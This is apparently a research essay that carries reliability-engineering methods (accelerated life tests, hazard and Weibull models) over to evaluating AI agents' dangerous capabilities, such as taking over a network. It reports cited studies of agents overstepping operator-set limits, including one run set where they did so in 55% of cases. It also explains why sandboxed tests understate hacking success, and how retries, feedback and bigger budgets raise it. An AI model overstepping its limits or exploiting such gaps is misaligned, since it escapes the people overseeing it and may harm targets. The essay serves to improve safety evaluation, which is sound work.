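| 3.5 | 25 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 38.3 | 0.955 |
| 1 | 105 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 788 | 0.81 |

The test result is the same in every row, so the two survivors can't be used to determine which row is correct. A β of 2 is cautious only if the component wears out with use. Thomas writes that the main source of unreliability in nuclear weapon components has instead been production defects, which can push β below 1. A sample of two is also very likely to miss such defects. If 5% of units have one, two randomly chosen units will both be sound 90% of the time, and the 15 units in the original plan would all be sound 46% of the time.

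The original plan was not very demanding either, since it required just 50% confidence. At 95% confidence, 15 survivors support a reliability of only 0.82.

Another Sandia plan, for a capacitor, made the weaker assumption that β was at least 1. The engineers planned to test 90 units from 15 production lots for 20 hours each. If none failed, they could claim with 66% confidence that a unit's chance of breaking down in a one-hour exposure was no more than 0.0006.

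The variation in lifetime between units can also change with stress. Escobar and Meeker describe fatigue tests on a heat-resistant superalloy in which lifetimes appeared to vary more at low stress than at high stress. The statistical evidence for this change was not strong, but they still preferred a model that allowed for it, because metals usually behave this way and assuming constant variation could overestimate how long the weakest parts last in normal use.

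### Multipliers from a handbook

For decades, contractors who built electronics for the US military often predicted their reliability from MIL-HDBK-217, a handbook of failure rates. Its formula for one type of transistor is

λ = λ_b × π_T × π_R × π_S × π_Q × π_E.

The base failure rate λ_b comes from past data on similar parts. The other terms are multipliers for temperature, power rating, voltage, quality and environment. Analysts added the failure rates of all the parts in a device and took the inverse of the total to get the mean time between failures.

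*Critique of MIL-HDBK-217* (Peter, Das and Pecht, 2015) argues that the method is beyond repair. The handbook's developers fitted failure rates to data without modelling what causes parts to fail, and assumed that every part fails at a constant rate (β = 1). The environment multiplier covers broad categories such as "ground mobile" and does not distinguish vibration from humidity or bending.

The formulas could also produce absurd results outside the range of the original data. In the 1970s, analysts applied a model for 4K memory chips to 64K chips, which hold 16 times as much. It predicted a mean time between failures of 13 seconds. The Air Force issued a revised handbook in 1979, partly to address this problem.

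Most errors became more obvious once someone tested the equipment. In 1987 the Army tested candidate radios from nine vendors for its SINCGARS programme, and the results differed greatly from the handbook predictions.

| Vendor | Predicted hours between failures | Observed hours between failures | Predicted ÷ observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 811 | 98 | 8.3 |
| B | 1,269 | 74 | 17 |
| C | 1,845 | 2,174 | 0.85 |
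| D | 2,000 | 624 | 3.2 |
| E | 2,000 | 51 | 39 |
| F | 2,304 | 6,903 | 0.33 |
| G | 2,450 | 472 | 5.2 |
| H | 2,840 | 1,160 | 2.4 |
| I | 3,080 | 3,612 | 0.85 |

The predictions differ by less than a factor of four between the best and worst radios, while the observed figures differ by a factor of 135. The radios from vendors D and E had the same prediction, but one ran 12 times as long between failures as the other. An Army buyer relying on the predictions would have picked vendor I's radio over vendor F's, even though vendor F's was almost twice as reliable.

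A later survey of American defence systems found that every prediction was too high, by factors from 1.2 to 218. By contrast, 12 of 14 commercial and aviation products that Peter and colleagues list were more reliable than a handbook had predicted. An aircraft's yaw damper, which reduces side-to-side swings, ran about 56,000 hours between failures, against a prediction of 4,600. Some of these predictions came from a telecommunications handbook modelled on the military one. Critics of the handbooks collected these cases, so they may not be typical. But the errors go in both directions, so no fixed correction would make the predictions accurate.

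There are plausible reasons for both kinds of error. The handbook covers only components, and two surveys in the 1990s attributed 22% and 16% of failures in electronic systems to parts. The rest came from design, manufacturing, software and other causes. Even a perfect prediction for the parts would then overstate the system's time between failures by a factor of between 4.5 and 6. The handbook could also understate it, because its data were often out of date and analysts assigned new components the failure rates of older, worse ones.

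As early as 1961, published tests contradicted the constant rate by showing failure rates that fell with time, but its supporters dismissed the results as anomalies. The handbook was easy to use, and contracts often required it. In a 2008 survey by a US Navy centre, 80% of respondents still used it, although one of its proponents had conceded in 1990 that it "is not intended to predict field reliability".

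Peter and colleagues would replace it with models of each physical failure mechanism. They acknowledge that engineers often do not know what conditions a device will meet, which these models require, and may struggle to combine many mechanisms into one prediction for a complex system.

### From developmental tests to operational tests

Testing the actual product removes the need for a handbook, but the result can still depend on who runs the test and how. The US military tests a new system during development and again in an operational test before full production. The operational test uses ordinary military personnel and conditions as close to the field as safety and cost allow.

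The National Research Council's *Operational Test and Evaluation* (2015) compares reliability estimates from developmental and operational tests of 44 major Army systems from 1995 to 2004. Each system's results from the two kinds of test were fairly close together in time and used the same measure of reliability. The developmental estimates were often too optimistic, and some systems met their requirement in developmental testing but missed it in operational testing.

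The council's expert panel gives four likely causes and proposes a remedy for each. Developmental tests use highly trained operators, so the panel suggests that ordinary units try the system early, especially its software, and report problems. The tests leave out enemy systems and countermeasures, but engineers could simulate the strain that evasive action puts on the equipment. Operators often know the sequence of events in advance, and the panel sees no reason why they usually need to. Finally, some functions are only modeled or simulated during the tests, which may be why problems with the connections between subsystems often first appear in operational testing. The panel therefore wants contractors to test the full system under realistic conditions before delivering it for developmental testing.

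Analysts can also reweight test results to match mission conditions. Suppose a vehicle spends 10% of its test on rough ground but will spend 80% of its mission time there. If it fails 10 times per 1,000 hours on rough ground and twice per 1,000 hours on smooth ground, the test average is 2.8 failures per 1,000 hours and the reweighted average is 8.4.

Paul Ellner, an Army reliability analyst, gave the panel an example in which reweighting developmental test results to match the planned missions was not enough to predict the results of an operational test. In the developmental tests, the contractor's technicians operated a vehicle with a turret while it stood still and drew power from the base. The turret accounted for 8% of the failure rate, which rose to 23.9% after reweighting. In the operational test, military personnel drove the vehicle on its own power, and the turret accounted for 60.4%.

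For every 100 failures elsewhere in the vehicle, the turret had about 9 in the developmental test, 31 after reweighting and 153 in the operational test. Reweighting can correct the proportions of conditions that were tested, but it can't account for failures that happen only in motion if the vehicle never moved during the test.

Setting a stricter target in developmental tests has the same limitation. Ellner recommended a target above the real requirement, because operational use brings new failure modes and makes some known ones more frequent. But he added that even 100% reliability in a developmental test could mean nothing if the test cannot bring out the failures that occur in operation.

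The panel supports both kinds of adjustment and recommends a database of past gaps from which statisticians could estimate future ones. It is cautious about the resulting models because the system's design keeps changing between the tests. It also wants officials to separate test results from model-based estimates, and to show how much the estimates change when the assumptions change.

### Where accelerated testing works

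The same panel wants the military to use accelerated life tests more. Operational tests are realistic but short, so they are poor at revealing fatigue, ageing and other problems that take years to develop. A few weeks of testing under normal conditions also requires extrapolating from the first weeks of a product's life to the rest of it.

Meeker, Escobar and Hong (2008) write in *Using Accelerated Life Tests Results to Predict Product Field Reliability* that accelerated life tests provide timely assessments of materials, components and subsystems. Engineers can also test whole systems this way, but Meeker, Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos list this among the pitfalls of accelerated testing. Different parts of a system respond differently to the same stress, so one acceleration factor is unlikely to fit them all.

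Thomas largely warns against extreme acceleration, but concludes that accelerated tests can support numerical predictions if engineers understand the failure mechanism and make reasonable assumptions about it. The risk grows as test conditions move further from those in use. Escobar and Meeker likewise advise engineers to confirm that the test produces the same failure mode seen in the field, to keep the extrapolation as short as possible and to check how sensitive the answer is to each assumption. They also repeat Evans's point that an accelerated test needs support from physics or experience, and that a lack of alternatives does not justify one.

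The insulation study met these conditions, with a known cause of failure and an acceleration factor of about seven. Engineers similarly test rolling bearings at three or more times their normal speed. The nylon study covered a much wider range, but it included temperatures as low as 37 °C, and the low-temperature specimens revealed the second mechanism. Those results took years to collect. A shorter programme at high temperatures would have produced a straight line that extrapolated to the wrong answer.

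## Do these models carry over to AI agents?

The mathematics carries over easily, because a model of lifetimes can describe the time until any event, including an agent completing a dangerous task. But engineers also rely on evidence about how test conditions change that time, and evaluators of AI agents mostly lack such evidence.

### From failures to dangerous successes

Computer security researchers worked out much of this adaptation long before language models existed. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues replaced product failure with a security breach, and time in use with attacker effort. They chose effort because a system nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. Effort could include money, hours and skill, and some of it could go into practising on a different system. The distribution of lifetimes then becomes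 a distribution of the effort needed for the next breach, and the hazard becomes the breach rate per unit of effort.

For an AI agent, tokens or hours can serve as the measure of effort. A failure mode corresponds to a success route, which is one distinct way the agent can complete the dangerous task.

| Reliability engineering | Evaluation of a dangerous capability |
|---|---|
| One unit on test | One run of the agent against a target |
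| Failure | Dangerous success, such as taking over a network |
| Lifetime | Tokens or hours until the agent succeeds |
| Stress, such as heat or voltage | Resources and access, such as tools, a network or human help |
| Failure mode | Success route |
| Normal use | Deployment conditions |
| Unit still working when the test ends | Run that uses up its budget without success |

Littlewood and colleagues modelled the chance that an attack succeeds for a given amount of effort. They did not model how much effort attackers will spend, because that is hard to find out and varies from one application to another.

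An agent's results vary between runs, just as lifetimes vary between units of the same product. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task in two general benchmarks, with random sampling switched off where the provider allowed it. Agents that solved a task on one run often failed it on another. This inconsistency is a serious flaw in an assistant, but it offers little protection against misuse, because an attacker who can retry needs only one success.

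A run can also end because the agent gives up, which has no close counterpart in a product test. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, models agents that may overstep the limits their operators set, and treats stopping as an event that competes with overstepping. The same approach works for dangerous successes. With a constant hazard s of success and g of giving up, the probability of success within T tokens is

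s/(s + g) × [1 − exp(−(s + g)T)].

Suppose s is 0.02 and g is 0.06 per million tokens. The agent succeeds in 14% of runs at 10 million tokens, and no budget can raise the success rate above 25%. But if a user's scaffold prevents the agent from quitting and s stays the same, it succeeds in 86% of runs at 100 million tokens. Evaluators therefore need to record why each run ended. Of the 102 agent-safety evaluations that Bouke audited, 79 did not separate runs that exhausted their budget from other failures.

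### The direction is reversed

Engineers see many failures in an accelerated test and predict fewer in normal use over the same period. A sandbox usually makes the event rarer than it would be in deployment, so evaluators see few successes and have to predict more. In the scale-accelerated model, the acceleration factor is then below 1, which Escobar and Meeker call deceleration. The formula still works, but the test produces much less data to put into it.

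Suppose an event has a hazard of 0.02 per million tokens under generous conditions and 0.001 under restrictive ones, a factor of 20. In 50 runs of 10 million tokens each, someone testing under the generous conditions would expect about nine events, and could divide the estimated hazard by 20 to get the hazard under restrictive conditions. Someone testing under the restrictive conditions would have a 61% chance of seeing no events, which would leave them without an estimate to multiply by 20. They would also struggle to find out that the factor was 20, because engineers estimate such factors by comparing results at several stress levels.

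A hidden second mechanism is just as dangerous when extrapolating upwards. In the nylon study, extrapolating down from high temperatures would have missed the reaction that dominates in storage. Someone who had measured only at the lowest temperatures and extrapolated upwards would have missed the other reaction and underestimated the degradation rate at 138 °C by a factor of about 11. When two processes run side by side, the true rate lies above a straight line extended from either end of the plot.

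Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, adapt accelerated testing to AI but keep its usual direction, from stressed tests to normal use. They describe three ways to make failures appear sooner: giving the system more tasks, feeding it corrupted or adversarial inputs, and disturbing its environment, for example with faulty tools. For agents, they add corrupted memory and traps in the content the agent reads. These tests are meant to reveal failures of the system's intended function, which includes staying within its permissions. If the intended function is hacking, the same stresses make a successful attack less likely, because faulty tools and corrupted memory make the agent worse at hacking.

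Their approach suits safeguards better than it suits the agent's own abilities. If the product is a filter that blocks dangerous requests, a dangerous output counts as a failure, and testers can attack the filter harder than most users would. When evaluators test the agent's abilities, they can exceed deployment conditions only by giving the agent more help than any likely user could. Redwood Research's comparison between 100 full-time contractors and lone terrorists relies on this reasoning, and it depends on the assumption that the contractors can get more out of the agent than the terrorists could.

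### Limits that vary by degree and limits that close a route

Tokens, hours and attempts vary by degree, so evaluators can run an agent at several levels of each, fit a curve and extend it, much as engineers do with voltage. A network connection, a particular tool or a human accomplice may instead give the agent a way to succeed that it didn't have before. Testing an offline agent at ten token budgets gives a good curve for offline performance, but that curve doesn't show how the agent would perform online. Evaluators can repeat the test with the connection on, but then they are measuring the new condition, not extrapolating to it.

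A sandbox limit can rule out some attacks while leaving others possible. If an attack takes at least 30 million tokens to prepare, its hazard is zero at any smaller budget, so a curve fitted to runs of up to 10 million tokens will not account for it. Partial network access, such as a list of permitted websites, may open some routes and leave others closed.

In *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005) modelled attacker activity as three processes and combined them into one estimate of the time needed to compromise part of a computer system. The estimate depended on the known vulnerabilities and the attacker's skill. The following example uses invented figures to show what happens when a sandbox closes one of two routes.

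Route A works anywhere and has a hazard λ_A of 0.02 per million tokens. Route B has a hazard λ_B of 0.2 per million tokens but works only with network access. Let n be 1 if the agent has a network connection and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of success within T million tokens is

P(T) = 1 − exp[−(λ_A + nλ_B)T].

At 10 million tokens, the agent succeeds in 1 − exp(−0.2), or 18%, of sandbox runs and 1 − exp(−2.2), or 89%, of deployment runs. The evaluators see only the sandbox success rate, which is consistent with any value of λ_B.

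| Hazard of route B, per million tokens | Success in the sandbox | Success in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 18% |
| 0.02 | 18% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 89% |
| 2 | 18% | almost 100% |

More runs wouldn't help. If k of m sandbox runs succeed, the probability of that result is proportional to

[1 − exp(−10λ_A)]^k × [exp(−10λ_A)]^(m−k).

λ_B doesn't appear in this expression, so a million runs would determine λ_A very precisely and leave λ_B completely open. Statisticians say that the data do not identify λ_B. When one failure mode hides another, engineers at least learn a minimum time for the hidden one. A run with route B closed doesn't provide even that.

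An acceleration factor can describe the example. The total hazard is 11 times as high in deployment, so an offline run of 110 million tokens would also have an 89% chance of success. But the factor of 11 can't be worked out from the offline results. The equivalence also fails if the target's owner fixes the flaw that route A exploits. The chance of success then falls to zero offline at any budget, while online it is still 86% at 10 million tokens.

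Evaluators can form an opinion about route B from other evidence. A model that does well on route A may be more skilled in general and so likely to do well on route B, but this assumes that the two abilities are correlated, which the sandbox did not test. Transcripts can also help a little. If the agent repeatedly tries to download something and gets an error, evaluators know it would have tried route B, but not whether it would have succeeded. Bouke's model makes a similar distinction between the chance that an agent attempts a forbidden action and the chance that the environment lets it take effect. Only 23 of the 102 audited evaluations even partly separated blocked attempts from effective ones.

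### What evaluators would have to assume

Evaluators who use a fitted curve to extrapolate from a sandbox to deployment have to assume that the agent can succeed by the same routes in both, that extra resources never make it perform worse, that the hazard keeps the shape it had during the test, and that the limits don't interact.

Engineers can often list the ways a component fails, but listing the ways an agent might succeed is much harder. Reliability is classically defined as the probability of working without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues point out that this definition requires a clear definition of failure, a known distribution of demands on the system, and bounded operating conditions. They argue that AI agents have none of these, so the definition "does not transfer directly".

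Evaluators can often define a dangerous event precisely, for example as retrieving a file from a protected machine, so defining the event is less of a problem for dangerous capabilities. The open-ended demands and conditions are more of a problem, because an attacker will choose those that favour the attack. Littlewood and colleagues similarly worried that human attackers might invent methods that neither the attackers nor the system's owner had imagined at the start. Evaluators can reasonably assume that attacks will follow the same routes as in the sandbox if deployment adds only a few more tokens or attempts, but not if it adds network access or new tools.

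Extra resources might make a particular agent worse, even though a user is free to ignore them. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gave two open models the same sequences of steps in shorter and longer versions. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered the models' accuracy on the opening steps shared by both versions. Longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect. Having more tools and documents to keep track of might lower an agent's accuracy in the same way.

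Defenders can also make the effect of access change over time. An online agent might progress faster at first, then lose its foothold once someone notices. A single acceleration factor cannot represent this, but Escobar and Meeker describe a general model in which a condition speeds up some events and delays others. Even where extra resources always help, the sandbox result is only a lower bound.

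The hazard may not stay constant either. Littlewood and colleagues expected it to fall if attackers try their most promising ideas first, and to rise if they learn from failed attempts. They thought these effects might cancel out. They also allowed that some systems might withstand unlimited effort. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, used data from intrusion experiments to propose three phases: learning, standard attacks and innovative attacks. They expected much more success in the standard phase than in the other two. Within that phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, as they would with a constant hazard, so ordinary reliability models might apply. But a test that ended during the learning phase would have given little idea of the later breach rate.

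Most of the debate about the hazard rates of AI agents concerns the opposite event, an agent failing during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents might have a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long. In 2026, Ord concluded that the hazard rate instead falls as a task goes on. Zhao argues that the usual data cannot show this because they combine tasks of different difficulty.

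Data on successful attacks have the same problem. Suppose the hazard of success is 0.1 per million tokens on half of the targets and 0.001 on the other half. The average starts at about 0.05. After 50 million tokens, the agent has broken into nearly all the easy targets, and the average for the remaining ones is 0.0017, although the hazard hasn't changed on any target. An evaluator who saw only the average might conclude that the agent becomes less likely to succeed the longer it works on a target.

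Zhao shows that repeated runs on the same tasks can help separate a change within tasks from differences between them, but only under further assumptions. One assumption is that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as they would be on their own, which the experiments with longer sequences contradict. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities can avoid part of this problem by running an agent many times on one target and recording how many tokens each success took. They can then estimate the hazard within the tested budget, but not beyond it.

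Loosening one limit at a time and combining the separate effects will also underestimate an agent's capabilities if an attack needs several things at once. An agent might need the network to find an exploit and then another 20 million tokens to adapt it. Neither internet access nor a larger token budget would help on its own, but the agent would succeed with both.

Bouke cites an experiment of 1,200 runs that varied whether an agent's constraints had weakened and whether it had an opportunity to overstep them. Agents overstepped in fewer than 10% of runs in three of the four combinations, but in 55% when their constraints had weakened and they had an opportunity. The experiment measured what agents tend to do, so interactions between resources could be smaller or larger, but there is no good reason to assume that they are absent.

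### Survival models of agents so far

Researchers have begun to fit survival models to agents' behaviour. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) models the number of steps until an agent first claims a reward, treats runs without a claim by step 20 as censored, and estimates the hazard at each step. Claiming a reward is harmless, but the method would work equally well for an agent's first successful break-in. Bouke's model is closer to dangerous capabilities, though it concerns whether agents exceed their authority, not how capable they are. Bouke warns that estimates from one budget don't carry over to another without a further model of how the hazards change.

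No published study appears to fit a survival model to the tokens or hours an agent needs to succeed at a dangerous task and then check the model's predictions under looser conditions. The statistical methods exist, but evaluators rarely publish the records needed to use them. Only 26 of the evaluations in Bouke's audit had even some step-by-step records released. For 90 of the audited evaluations, Bouke could not determine whether the agent knew its budget, which matters because an agent that knows it has little left may behave differently.

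Records from deployment are scarcer still, and without them nobody can check an acceleration factor against real use. These records must include exposure, meaning how much opportunity there was for the event to happen. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with self-driving cars that left autonomous mode during tests on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had 224 of these events and Zoox had 58, but Zoox had about seven times as many per mile. For dangerous capabilities, the equivalent records would count successful attacks and the tokens or hours attackers spent on all their attempts. According to Pan and colleagues, no such field records exist even for agents' failures at ordinary work, and attackers have little reason to publish theirs.

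## How far can results be extended to larger budgets and longer runs?

The token budget is the easiest sandbox limit to study, because evaluators can run an agent for a long time and then check how much it had achieved at each point. In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study of inference scaling, which is how a model's performance changes as it gets more computation at the time of use. The study covers 12 models and seven benchmarks, and the results differ so much between benchmarks that no single extrapolation rule fits them all.

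### What larger budgets added

The main experiment tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line work), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software), FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), HealthBench (medical questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). The study also used earlier runs of two hacking tests. In one, ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks with up to 50 million tokens per run. In the other, five models attempted The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated network, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

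Each of the six models attempted every task ten times. In five runs, the model was told whether each answer was right, and the run ended at the first correct one. In the other five, it was told only that its answer had been saved. The scaffold was deliberately simple. When a run's history passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers, but a second model ended the run if three answers in a row meant the same thing.

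The researchers summarised the runs in a cumulative success curve. For run i, let s_i be 1 if any of its answers was correct and 0 if none was, and let κ_i be the number of tokens the model had used when it first gave a correct answer. The curve for that run is

S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

The curve for a benchmark is the average of S_i(t) over all runs. (HealthBench gives partial credit, so there s_i is the best score the run reached.)

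This curve can never fall, because a correct answer still counts if the model later abandons it. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer of the runs without feedback, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then moved away from it. An attacker who can see that a break-in has worked loses nothing if the model then tries something else. But someone who asks a model for help with a biological procedure may not know which of its answers to trust, so the curve overstates that person's chance of success.

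The table shows how much the models gained, on average, between the largest budget that evaluators usually allow and the largest in the study.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
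| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The rows are hard to compare because the budgets grew by different factors. The budget for Humanity's Last Exam rose 78-fold, while the one for SWE-Bench Pro did not quite double. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a companion post, measures the two software benchmarks from 1 million tokens to 10 million and finds a gain of about 25%. Software tasks therefore benefit from more tokens, but the usual budgets already capture most of the benefit. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget about 600 times larger produced almost no gain. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the researchers used only 12 of its problems, so 11.7 points is about 1.4 problems.

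To check whether a curve was still rising when the tokens ran out, the researchers calculated its growth at the cap:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2.

Here y is the success rate in percent, so g is the number of percentage points the model would gain from a tenfold increase if it kept improving at the rate of the last doubling. A model that rose from 60% to 61.5% over the last doubling has a g of about 5. The researchers treated a g below 1 as weak growth.

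All ten models were above that line on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens. But the line is low, because two late successes among a model's 355 runs (five on each of 71 tasks) are enough to put it above 1. The roughly 8% of tasks that models solved only with 10 million tokens or more are stronger evidence. AISI adds that the latest models scored even higher with budgets above 100 million tokens.

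Newer models generally gained more from large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. McFadyen and colleagues looked at six of the benchmarks task by task and found that newer models could solve more tasks on all six, solved them more consistently on all but HealthBench, and used fewer tokens on four. A budget large enough to show an older model's full capability may therefore be too small for its successor, and an evaluator who keeps the old cap will underestimate the newer model by more than the older one.

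### What success at 1 million tokens implies about 10 million

Suppose an agent succeeds in 20% of its runs on a set of hacking tasks with 1 million tokens per run. If each further million tokens gives it another 20% chance of solving any task it hasn't yet solved, its success rate at 10 million tokens is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. But if it always solves a fifth of the tasks within 1 million tokens and can't solve the rest at all, its success rate at 10 million is still 20%.

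Now suppose that every task takes at least 5 million tokens of work. Any agent, however skilled, would fail every run at 1 million tokens, so those failures are not evidence about its ability. If the hazard after the first 5 million tokens is the same as in the constant case, the agent succeeds in 67% of runs at 10 million (1 − 0.8⁵).

| | Constant hazard | Easy and impossible tasks | Minimum of 5 million tokens |
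|---|---|---|---|
| Success at 1 million tokens | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Two runs of the same task both succeed at 1 million | 4% | 20% | 0% |
| Success at 2 million | 36% | 20% | 0% |
| Success at 10 million | 89% | 20% | 67% |

Evaluators can distinguish a constant hazard from a mixture of easy and impossible tasks without using more tokens per run, by running each task at least twice and keeping the results for each task. With 50 tasks and two runs of each, a constant hazard would produce about two tasks on which both runs succeed, and the mixture would produce ten. The timing of successes also helps distinguish the two. Under a constant hazard, successes continue throughout the run, with about 11 of the 20 percentage points coming in the first half-million tokens and 9 in the second. If the easy tasks take only about 100,000 tokens, nearly all the successes come early and the curve is flat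 long before 1 million.

Real results look more like the mixture. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, reports that on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. According to an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian that Zhao cites, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs across METR's data, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent.

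If an agent fails a task on every run, more runs at the same budget can't show whether the task is impossible for it or just needs more tokens. Evaluators can test this directly by raising the budget on those tasks, but they may have to raise it a lot. AISI estimates that the full attack in The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If the test had been capped at 10 million, every model would have scored zero for completion, including those that could finish with more.

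Partial progress is a clue to whether a larger budget would help, and evaluators can get it without running one. An agent that has finished 20 of a task's 32 steps when its tokens run out is a better candidate for a larger budget than one that stopped at step 3 and spent the rest of the run repeating a failed command. Evaluators can also use similar tasks to estimate the minimum number of tokens a task needs. AISI took 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks that agents had solved and recorded the fewest tokens any agent had needed for each. These minimums rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human needs, with a fitted exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, though individual tasks varied widely. The data exclude tasks that need more tokens than the cap allows, so the estimate doesn't account for them.

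There is some evidence that minimum budgets matter beyond The Last Ones. The AI Security Institute and Irregular calculated the cost per success on difficult hacking challenges, meaning the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. As they allowed longer runs, this cost first fell and then rose. If cost is proportional to tokens, a constant hazard would make the cost per success the same for any run length, because every token would have the same chance of producing a success. A mixture of tasks with different constant hazards could only make it rise, because the easy tasks are solved first. The initial fall therefore means that the hazard started low and then increased, as it would if the agent had to do groundwork before it could succeed.

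### One long attempt or many short ones

An attacker with 10 million tokens can spend them on one long run or on ten runs of 1 million. Under a constant hazard the choice makes no difference. For other shapes, suppose the number of tokens to success follows a Weibull distribution with scale η and shape β. The chance that at least one of k runs succeeds on a total budget of B tokens is

1 − exp[−k^(1−β) × (B/η)^β].

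Choosing between one long run and many short ones involves the same tradeoff between units and hours that Sandia's engineers made when they tested two components for longer instead of testing 15. Suppose one long run succeeds at a task half the time, and we replace it with ten runs, each a tenth as long. If the Weibull shape parameter β is 0.5, so that an agent that hasn't succeeded early is probably stuck, at least one of the ten runs succeeds 89% of the time. If β is 2, so that the agent builds on what it has already done, that falls to 7%. If the task needs at least 5 million tokens, ten runs of 1 million tokens each will all fail.

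McFadyen and colleagues made this comparison on their five main benchmarks by calculating what the models would have achieved if the same total budget had been split into ten parts.

| Benchmark | Total budget | One long run | Ten short runs | Budget at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
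| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

Fresh attempts helped most on the two question-and-answer benchmarks, where a model has no files or machines to set up. On the other three, a single long run was better until the total budget was close to the cap. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

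The comparison is somewhat biased against long runs, because many of them ended before using all their tokens. A run that stops at 2 million tokens because the model keeps giving the same answer leaves the other 8 million unused, while ten separate runs can keep using tokens. The figures for ten runs also count a task as solved if any run solved it, so the user has to be able to recognise the right answer.

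The hacking tests were not part of this comparison, so it is still unclear how best to divide a hacking budget between long runs and restarts. The minimum of 30 million tokens for The Last Ones suggests that long attacks need long runs. For a short task on a target the attacker can copy and reset, restarting may be a better use of the same tokens. An evaluator who doesn't know which applies should try both and keep the higher result.

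### When a curve levels off

A flat curve may not mean that the model has reached its limit, because the rules for ending runs can also stop progress. In the AISI study, models given feedback failed 31.3% of their runs on SWE-Bench Pro. They ran out of tokens in only 0.3% of runs, and the other 31% ended because they kept giving the same answer. A budget of 60 million tokens would have changed almost nothing, only because the rule about repeated answers would still have ended those runs. A different scaffold might have prompted the model to discard its approach and start again.

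HealthBench shows that a model's score can level off as its budget grows even when the model has a large unused ability. The models gained 0.3 points from a much larger budget, yet ten short runs beat one long run by 28 points. These figures are on different scales, because in the second comparison an answer is counted as right if it scores above the median. The plateau holds for a single run under this protocol, but someone could get more from the model by asking ten times and choosing well.

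Scores can also plateau because an evaluation limits the number of answers. Allowing more than one answer per run raised success by between 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 when it wasn't. Attackers trying to get into a machine receive this kind of feedback automatically, so scores from an evaluation that allows one submission and gives no feedback may level off well below what the same model could achieve for an attacker.

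On TerminalBench, by contrast, the token budget was one of the limits. With feedback, 39% of failed runs used up their tokens, and all six models were still improving at the cap, so the results are lower bounds for that reason alone.

Comparing models under the same protocol can help explain why performance plateaus. On FrontierMath, the older models levelled off while newer ones kept improving under the same rules, so the rules alone can't explain the plateau. It might still disappear with a scaffold better suited to the older models. On The Last Ones, the slopes alone would not have distinguished the weakest model from the strongest. The oldest and newest of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, both had flat curves at 100 million tokens. The researchers think Sonnet 4.5 had gone as far as it could, while Mythos Preview had little left to gain because it had already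 completed most of the attack.

A plateau is better evidence of a limit in the model if the runs had tokens left, the agent was free to change its approach, and neither restarts nor feedback helped. Few published results meet all of these conditions. The AI Security Institute notes that METR's results suggest larger budgets may not keep improving performance on all software tasks, so some plateaus probably do reflect limits in the model.

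### Time horizons and longer tasks

Budgets matter partly because long tasks need long runs, and the best-known measure of how well agents handle long tasks is METR's time horizon. The 50% time horizon is the length of task on which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. METR measures length by how long a human expert takes, so a horizon of two hours doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. It pays professionals to do most of the tasks, runs each agent about six times per task, and fits a curve that is equivalent to

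S(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^b],

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

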